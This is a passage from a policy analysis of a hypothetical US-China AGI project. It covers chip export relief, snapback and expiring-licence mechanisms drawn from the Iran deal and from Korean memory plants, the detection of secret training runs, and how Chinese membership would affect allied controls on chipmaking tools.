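A single project's computing power might not grow as fast as the world's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports the same figure for individual systems, finding that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. The record for the largest AI data centre has risen faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth could also slow. Epoch AI sees signs that it already has, though they are not statistically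 significant.

The assumption that China adds nothing is much weaker. Huawei is making chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s this year and could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese memory. Including these chips in the example requires actual quantities, so suppose the leader starts with a million H100-equivalents and China keeps 200,000. The table shows China's compute as a share of the leader's two years after deliveries stop.

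| Leader's growth per year | China adds no chips | China adds 250,000 a year | China adds 1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 9% | 31% | 98% |
| 2-fold | 5% | 18% | 55% |
| 2.5-fold | 3% | 11% | 35% |
| 3.3-fold | 2% | 6% | 20% |

The last column is extreme because it gives a single project everything Huawei makes. The middle column assumes about a quarter of that output, which may be too low because it leaves out other Chinese chip designers, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies already own. With 2.5-fold growth, the delivered chips account for only 3 of the 11 percentage points. Chinese factories supply the rest, which is another reason to keep chipmaking tools out of the agreement. Chinese production would matter less if the leader had more chips. If the leader started with five million H100-equivalents and China kept one million, adding 250,000 a year would leave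 China at about 5 per cent after two years.

China's share of computing power would fall only if the United States kept adding more. It would stay large if American companies ran out of money or electricity, or if the United States had also agreed to limit its own training.

The chips also do not get slower as their share shrinks. At half their top speed, 200,000 H100s can do 10²⁷ operations in about two months, and they could still do so in 2029. Training methods will have improved by then too. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, those chips could do two years from now what 800,000 can do today. The calculation is therefore reassuring about China overtaking the United States, but much less so about China secretly building a model that is dangerous at any date.

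### The Iran deal's snapback

Governments have tested one snapback of this kind. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and set out how the sanctions could return.

Any country in the deal could start the process by notifying the Council of an issue it believed to be "significant non-performance", so each country decided for itself what qualified. Before that, the deal provided for a dispute procedure in which officials had 15 days to settle the matter and foreign ministers had another 15. A three-member Advisory Board could also give a non-binding opinion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*. Each side appointed one member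 and the third was independent.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts this stage at 35 days or more, followed by 30 days at the Security Council, so the whole process could take a little over two months. A country still dissatisfied after the first stage could take a milder step and stop keeping its own commitments "in whole or in part", according to RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*.

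A veto could not stop the sanctions from returning. Normally the Security Council votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can block them. Under this arrangement, the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. If that resolution failed, for lack of votes or because of a veto, the old sanctions returned automatically after the thirtieth day.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that on 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. Under the normal procedure, nine votes would have been just enough to reimpose sanctions, but Russia or China would presumably have vetoed the resolution. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

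The three countries' right to use the snapback would also have expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the parties adopted the deal. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that they offered to extend that right if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its enriched uranium. When that failed, they had to act before the deadline or lose the power. A fixed expiry date can therefore push governments into a snapback they might otherwise have put off.

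Russia and China could still use their vetoes at the next stage. On 17 September 2026 they blocked a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it. The panel had never started work because the Council never approved its members, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia argues that Resolution 2231 has expired and that the Council has finished with the matter, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports. The sanctions remain formally in force, but Russia and China do not accept them.

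A veto would matter less for chip controls, because they are American law. BIS could cancel licences quickly and enforce the decision without a UN vote. But a joint project's inspectors would be as vulnerable as the UN panel if the partners had to renew their mandate by consensus, because China could block renewal when inspections were most needed. The partners should appoint inspectors for the whole life of the agreement and replace them by a procedure that no single member can block.

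Restoring the sanctions also didn't help inspectors track Iran's nuclear programme. They have been unable to verify its 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. After the snapback, Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement for resuming inspections. Restoring chip controls would probably disrupt inspections in China too, since China would have little reason to admit inspectors once it had lost the relief.

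### Relief that expires

A government can make a snapback less necessary by granting relief that expires. Washington does this for Samsung's memory-chip plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian. These plants used to receive most American equipment without a licence. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave their owners 120 days' notice that this exemption would end. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade.

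According to TrendForce, under the system that replaced the old permission, Samsung and SK Hynix submit a list of the types and quantities of equipment they need for the year, and American officials review it. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported the first annual approval just before the old permission lapsed on 31 December 2025.

This arrangement has an advantage over the Iranian one because relief ends if officials do nothing, so nobody has to allege or prove a breach. A joint project could receive chips in the same way, through a yearly licence for a stated quantity.

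The Korean experience also shows how annual permission can become tied to a company's other business. SK hynix wanted a further licence to expand its Dalian plant and argued that the revenue would help pay for two plants in New York, in which its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that Solidigm's executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. The department neither granted the licence nor formally refused it. On 4 December The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had given up the New York project, partly because of a weak market for its chips. The separate 2027 licence to keep Dalian running was still under negotiation in early November, eight weeks before the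 current one expires.

Chinese negotiators could expect the same treatment every autumn, with American officials asking for soybean purchases or a factory in Ohio before they renewed the chip relief. The relief was made to expire so that it would depend on China's conduct on AI, and unrelated demands would weaken that link.

Expiring relief also encourages the buyer to stock up. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks* that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027 while their future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. They may have other reasons, but a company that fears a refusal next year has good cause to buy more this year. China would probably stockpile chips too, so a yearly licence would need a firm limit on quantity, like the one in the Korean licences.

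### Finding a secret programme

China could follow every rule at the joint site while training a rival model elsewhere, using methods its researchers had learned at the project. Inspectors at the site would find nothing wrong, so the relief would continue. Detecting such violations is the weakest part of any snapback, even one that is fast and can't be vetoed.

Scher and colleagues expect each party to their proposed halt to want assurance that the others are not running secret projects. They propose looking for undeclared chips through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, monitoring of power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. They consider this practical because frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips. They warn that it could become impractical if chips spread widely or AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

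Breaches would be harder to detect under a joint project without a general ban. Under the halt, any large undeclared cluster is a violation, so finding the building is enough. Under a joint project, Chinese companies could lawfully own large data centres for hospitals, shops and factories. A secret training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 210 megawatts if it used Huawei chips and was as power-efficient as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Satellites could see a site that big, but not what it was computing.

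Nuclear inspectors have better evidence than inspectors of AI training would, because enriching uranium leaves particles that they can wipe off a wall and analyse, while a training run leaves files, log entries and electricity records. Even so, Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and Western leaders revealed it only in 2009, after their intelligence agencies had watched it for some time.

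A snapback is better at ending a long programme than at preventing a short one, because a short programme may finish before anyone discovers it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose American intelligence had a 25 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme in any given year. A six-month training run would then finish unnoticed 87 per cent of the time (0.75^0.5 ≈ 0.87). Even if the chance of discovery were 80 per cent a year, the run would finish unnoticed 45 per cent of the time.

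Even if the United States discovered a secret Chinese programme, it might not be able to prove the breach to other governments. An intelligence agency that learned of the programme from a source inside a Chinese laboratory would be reluctant to reveal its evidence, so China could deny everything and other governments would have to take Washington's word. China would face the same problem if it suspected an American company of hiding a model. A low standard of proof would make the snapback quick but easy to abuse, while a high one would make it nearly useless against a well-hidden programme.

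### What Beijing would want

The United States has changed its chip policy so often that China would fear losing the relief even if it kept its promises. Iran's experience would not reassure China. American law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. President Trump declined to do so in October 2017, although inspectors had reported no serious breach, and he abandoned the deal the following year. If the United States had to certify China's compliance every year, a president could likewise use the certification as a chance to leave the agreement.

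Iran had few remedies. It could stop keeping its own commitments, as it eventually did, or complain through the dispute procedure, as it did in 2020. Crowell & Moring's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* expected that complaint to have little immediate effect. Resolution 2231 protected existing contracts from retroactive sanctions only if they were consistent with both the deal and the old sanctions, which was almost no protection. Iran was better protected when the United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, because most Council members held that the United States had lost that right by leaving the deal. A joint project could adopt the same rule for any member that stopped keeping its own promises.

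Beijing would also want a neutral panel to judge American complaints. A complaint could suspend deliveries at once, and the panel could then have 60 days to rule. If Washington lost, it would resume deliveries and compensate China for the delay. With the leader's compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a 60-day delay makes a delivery worth about 14 per cent less relative to the frontier, so Washington would owe 16 per cent more chips. But neither government has a good record of accepting such rulings on security. China rejected the 2016 arbitration on the South China Sea, and the United States rejected a 2022 World Trade Organization ruling against its steel tariffs. Each would therefore want a guarantee that did not depend on the other obeying a panel.

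Escrow is one such guarantee. A neutral party holds something valuable until both sides have done what they promised. The United States and Iran used it in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations. Washington moved about $8 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which released the money once the American hostages had left Tehran. Another $1 billion, from Iranian deposits that American banks handed over later, went into an account to pay awards made by a tribunal in The Hague, which had three American judges, three Iranian judges and three from other countries.

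Chips would make a poor deposit. At the same growth rate, a chip that spends a year in a Swiss warehouse loses 60 per cent of its value relative to the leader's compute, so the partners would have to keep replacing the stock. The chips would also remain under American export law, so Switzerland would have to defy Washington to hand them over. Model weights would work better, since the control list no longer covers them. A custodian could hold an encrypted copy and give China the key if the United States left without a favourable ruling. China could deposit money or the weights of its own best models on matching terms. American officials might find this hard to accept, but it would penalise an unjustified American exit, as Beijing would want.

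Staged deliveries are another safeguard, and they work especially well when compute is growing fast. If China's yearly delivery grows 2.5-fold along with the leader's compute, each new delivery is 1.5 times as large as all the earlier ones together. China would always have more to gain from the next delivery than it already held, which would give it a reason to keep complying. This advantage disappears if growth falls below twofold a year, because China would then hold more chips than the next delivery would bring. It also disappears if the agreement has a known last delivery, because after that China would have no further deliveries to lose.

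The two governments should also exchange steps that are equally easy to reverse. The United States could offer remote access to its chips in return for Chinese rare-earth licences, since either government can stop its part at once. It could deliver chips if China opened its data centres to inspectors, since neither government can undo its part. Trading chips for rare-earth licences would leave Washington exposed, because Beijing could keep the chips and stop the licences.

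In the agreement, Beijing could promise American manufacturers a steady supply of rare earths for as long as the chip relief lasted, while keeping the right to reduce the supply in proportion if Washington cut the relief. Washington would gain more from this than Beijing, because a proportional rule would limit the retaliation. But even limited retaliation would hurt American car and weapons makers, whether or not Washington had good reason to cut the relief, and a president might overlook Chinese cheating to avoid it.

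China's rare-earth leverage also weakens over time. American buyers can build up stocks, and in 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. A promise about rare earths would protect China best in the first few years of a project, while China was still waiting for most of its chips.

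## What would Chinese membership do to allied controls?

American law covers nearly every advanced AI chip, so Washington could ease or reimpose most limits on chip sales to China by itself. To stop China from making its own chips, it needs help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each of these governments restricts its companies' sales to China partly because Washington asks it to. If China joined the United States in an AGI project, those companies would ask why they still had to give up the sales. Although the project would not need any chipmaking tools, it would probably do the most damage to the controls on them.

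### Four suppliers and no treaty

| Supplier | What China cannot easily replace | The supplier's own rules | Direct American control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Licences for advanced deep-ultraviolet machines since September 2023 | Exempt from the December 2024 foreign direct product rules on tools |
| Japan | Tools from Tokyo Electron, Nikon and others | Licences for 23 kinds of equipment since July 2023 | Exempt from the same rules |
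| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Mainly an older list of strategic goods, plus limits on transferring memory technology | Covers its high-bandwidth memory and some of its tools |
| Taiwan | TSMC's manufacturing | Licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | Covers the AI chips that TSMC makes |

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking tools in January 2023 but never published it. Each government then wrote its own rule and decides its own licence applications. Japan's rule makes licences easier to get for exports to 42 friendly countries. It does not mention China, which is not one of the 42.

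The main formal body for coordinating export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on lists of dual-use goods and then control their own exports. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so it has struggled to update its lists since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes how Washington has turned to smaller groups of like-minded states.

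Washington also uses its own law to encourage allies to keep their controls close to American ones. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its December 2024 rules on chipmaking tools because they had similar controls, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. An ally that keeps its rules close to the American ones can therefore issue the licences itself. In September 2024, for example, the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older ASML models that Washington had been restricting directly.

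The rules still differ on repairs. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron may service advanced tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not.

### What the MATCH Act would ask of allies

The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) argues that American controls are stricter than allied ones, so allied companies fill the orders that American toolmakers have to refuse. The MATCH Act's sponsors want to close this gap. As first introduced in April, the bill would have banned sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines anywhere in China and named five Chinese chip companies in the statute, according to Tom's Hardware (*Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*).

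The version offered to the defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have American officials list the essential machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The officials would then ask allies to adopt a presumption of denial for sending those machines anywhere in China or almost anything to those factories, and to require licences for servicing. The countrywide rule would exempt foreign-owned plants already in China, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's.

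Allies would have 240 days to comply under the June text, with one possible extension of 60 days. Reports on the current negotiations give a deadline of 150 days. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to its companies. The June text allows this for any machine containing even one chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which must include nearly every modern chipmaking tool.

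If an ally complied and later weakened its controls, the department would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Lenient licensing would count as weakening, so a Dutch government that kept its rule on paper but approved most Chinese orders would lose control of the licences.

The Dutch have objected more strongly than usual. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament "We will not simply be told what to do" and said he would ask Washington not to enforce the act. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros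 Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on the company's sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML would lose money under the act, but Huawei's progress gives his argument some support. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the premise that Washington can align allied controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

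The act would keep the controls on tools in place after China joined the project, because an ally that relaxed its controls would soon face American ones. But the June text would last five years, while the AI Overwatch Act guarantees a ban on Blackwell sales for only 18 months. A president could then license Nvidia's best chips for a project with China while ASML remained under the tool rules for another three and a half years, and the Dutch could reasonably object.

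### How a Chinese seat could loosen the controls

The first complaint would be about money. In the earlier example of a cluster equal to a million H100s, China paid $9 billion of the cost. Much of that would go to Nvidia, and some to SK Hynix and TSMC. ASML would gain only indirectly, if TSMC bought more machines. The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML would ask the Dutch government for permission to sell to China too, with a better case than it has today.

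The Dutch government could also find it harder to defend its export licence refusals in court. It introduced its 2023 rule under a provision of EU law that lets a member state restrict exports of goods that aren't on the EU's control list if it does so for reasons of public security or human rights. A company that had lost a sale could argue that selling China a lithography machine can't be a serious security threat if China is trusted as a partner in building AGI.

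An understanding with Washington does not by itself give an allied government the legal power to refuse a sale, as a 1969 Japanese case shows. A Tokyo court found that the Japanese government had acted unlawfully when it refused, because of the Western embargo, to let exhibitors send some equipment to a trade fair in China. The law at the time allowed export limits only for economic reasons. The court awarded no damages, and Japan later made security a legal ground for limiting exports.

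The Dutch government's best defense of its export controls would be that the joint project is supervised, unlike a factory in Shanghai. That argument is strong if the project's chips stay in a guarded building in Geneva, but weak if the project ships chips to China, because the government would then have to explain why American hardware can go there and Dutch hardware can't.

Exceptions would also make the controls harder for customs officers to enforce. As long as no B200 may go to China, an officer who finds one on its way there knows the shipment is illegal. If the project could send B200s to a site near Shanghai, the officer would have to match serial numbers to a licence that another government may have issued, and smugglers could get chips through with a convincing copy of the paperwork.

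Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, exploited this kind of gap in the early 1980s. It sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines by describing them as simpler models that needed no special permission. American officials believed the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The sale became public only in 1987.

Better tracking would help with chips. Faisal writes that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously voluntary monitoring software. But an officer cannot use the software to determine whether a crate of Dutch spare parts is going to a project site or to SMIC.

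Other countries would want the same terms as China. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks have put loans for some data centres there on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. Malaysia lost business because some of its customers might pass chips to China. If China then got chips through the project, Malaysia would ask Washington to restore its supply, and Washington would find it hard to refuse on security grounds.

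### How it could hold them together

The project could instead make the controls simpler, if it became the only authorised way for Chinese organisations to use the best chips. Any restricted chip that a Chinese company obtained elsewhere would then be illegal, whatever its purpose. But Chinese companies now have several lawful routes, including H200 licences, graphics cards that need no licence and small rentals abroad. Washington would have to close some of these routes, which Chinese companies would fight to keep. Otherwise, the project would just add another exception to the existing ones.

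A treaty could also replace the unpublished understandings with one set of rules on tools, servicing and memory. Sefcovic says the EU is ready to coordinate more closely with Washington "on an equal footing", which is roughly what common rules would offer. American toolmakers would also benefit, because their competitors could no longer do repairs that American firms are barred from doing.

If allies could vote on relaxing chip controls, they would share responsibility for the decision. Major decisions under Forethought's plan need six of the nine founding members, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block one by voting together against it. Allies with that power could hardly complain that Washington had secretly favoured Nvidia.

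China would get votes too if it bought shares. It could then help decide whether its own rivals were in good standing, and Russia's record in the Wassenaar Arrangement shows how a target of the controls can obstruct them from inside. The suppliers could avoid this by settling export rules in a separate committee without China.

Membership might also protect allies from Chinese retaliation, which has been costly. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule on lithography machines, Beijing announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their intervention within two months.

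New regulations from April 2026 let China take countermeasures against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Controls that the Netherlands adopted itself would give Beijing a weaker excuse for countermeasures than American rules imposed on a Dutch company. But the metals case shows that Beijing also retaliates against an ally's own rules, and as a member of the project, China could threaten to leave unless the allies relaxed their controls. Membership would lower the risk of retaliation only while Beijing valued the project more than access to the machines.

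### What CoCom did with exceptions

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Through it, the United States, Japan and most NATO countries restricted exports of strategic goods to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty, but its members agreed unanimously on lists of controlled goods, and each country enforced them at home. The chip allies also enforce their controls at home, but they lack the common procedure for exceptions that CoCom had.

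A government that wanted one of its companies to sell an embargoed item submitted the case to the committee, and any member could block it. Members argued about the details from the start. In minutes released by the CIA, the British delegate suggested that members could apply when they were satisfied that a sale was "of no consequence from a security point of view". The American government applied often in the 1970s. Requests to sell computers were so common that *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, from a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists the approved ones in a separate table.

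The procedure could also tighten the embargo, because the members all used it and could stop granting exceptions at the same time. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington persuaded the other members to stop granting significant exceptions for Soviet buyers, and the policy lasted until 1989.

CoCom's treatment of China is less reassuring. In the 1980s the West saw China as a partner against the Soviet Union, and applications to sell there multiplied. Members agreed at a high-level meeting in 1985 to handle them faster, according to the National Academies. They could soon approve many sales to China with little consultation, an arrangement known as the "green line". When American officials later wanted to undo some of this, British officials resisted, partly because they wanted easier trade for Hong Kong before its return to China in 1997, a goal unrelated to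 countering the Soviet Union.

CoCom's members closed it after the Soviet Union had gone, not because of its exceptions. The greatest strain came when Washington acted alone. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and that same summer he extended an agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the pipeline contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The Dutch could make the same objection if Washington sold AI chips to China while forbidding ASML to sell machines there.

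### The H200 as a test

No allied government appears to have loosened its own controls after the January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales, which suggests that American relief does not quickly set off a chain of demands. The Dutch and European objections of November were to tighter rules, not to Nvidia's licences, and concerned sovereignty, competition and the reach of American law.

This is modest evidence that the controls can survive some American inconsistency. But the H200 was an easy case. Every H200 contains a processor from TSMC, and many contain Korean memory, so two of the four suppliers stood to profit from the sales. Beijing also kept most of the chips out, so allied companies had little to envy. A joint project that bought new Nvidia chips every year would be a more visible and lasting exception.

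The decision may also have made allies slower to tighten their controls, without leading them to relax any. It is harder to persuade the Dutch parliament that Chinese access to computing power is an emergency when Washington has licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies. This effect would not appear in a list of licences.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's cooperation matters more than any other supplier's. American law already covers the AI chips that TSMC makes, but someone still has to check who is buying them. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI product, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese company that had ordered it. Taipei put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list the following year, and it could also refuse to license shipments to a project that it considered a threat to the island.

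Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and opposes its membership in organizations made up of states. Taiwan has still joined some international bodies alongside China without being designated a state. It joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002, three weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory". Both also belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, where Taiwan takes part under the name Chinese Taipei.

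Taiwan's experience at the World Health Organization was worse. It attended the annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but only by yearly invitation, and the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. If the AGI project admitted Taiwan, the founding document should therefore make its admission permanent, although Beijing would have the most power to refuse at that stage.

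TSMC could join even if Taiwan did not. Forethought's plan would let companies worth more than $1 trillion buy shares, and TSMC passed that mark in 2025. Beijing might accept TSMC more easily than Taiwan's government. But companies would get no votes, so Taiwan would make the project's processors without any say in whether China received them.

Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack. If China came to rely on a steady supply of TSMC's chips through the project, it would have more to lose from a war. But Taipei would have reasons to object. It might fear that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it were China's partner on AGI, and a decision made without Taiwan would not ease that fear.

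Taiwan might fit best on the separate suppliers' committee. In 2022 the United States proposed regular talks on chips with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and officials from all four met online in February 2023. China objected and South Korea was cautious, but nobody had to decide whether Taiwan was a state. An informal committee, like CoCom, could include Taiwan and set the project's export rules while China sat on the project's board.

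### Who should grant the exemption?

Washington could exempt the project from the chip controls by itself. This would be quick, since BIS could license a named site without changing any rule, and no ally could delay the project to win concessions for its own companies. But American diplomats would then find it harder to persuade the Dutch government to refuse the next Chinese order, because Washington had not consulted it about the exemption.

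Alternatively, all the suppliers could agree on the exemption first. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, did this for India. Washington wanted India as a friend, but the exemption still took more than three years. Washington announced in July 2005 that it intended to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, and the group approved the exemption by consensus in September 2008.

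An agreed exemption for China would probably take longer, and each supplier might ask for something in return. The Dutch might want Congress to drop the MATCH Act, and the South Koreans might want lasting permission for their plants in China instead of annual licences. Unanimous agreement also wouldn't stop others from seeking the same treatment. After the Indian exemption, China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan. It said that an earlier agreement covered them, but many other suppliers doubted this.

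A compromise would borrow CoCom's procedure without giving every member a veto. Washington would propose an exemption for a named site, a stated number of chips and a fixed term. The suppliers would have perhaps 30 days to object, silence would count as consent, and two objections would block the proposal. The exemption would not cover chipmaking tools. The United States would give up some freedom, which Congress might dislike, but it would keep its licensing power and could still refuse a shipment that everyone else had approved.

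How much Washington involves its allies should depend on the project's size. A pilot with a few hundred H200s in Switzerland would need little or no relief from export controls, and Washington could simply inform its allies. For a cluster of a million chips, every allied government would face questions from its exporters on the day of the announcement, and it could answer them much more easily if it had taken part in the decision.
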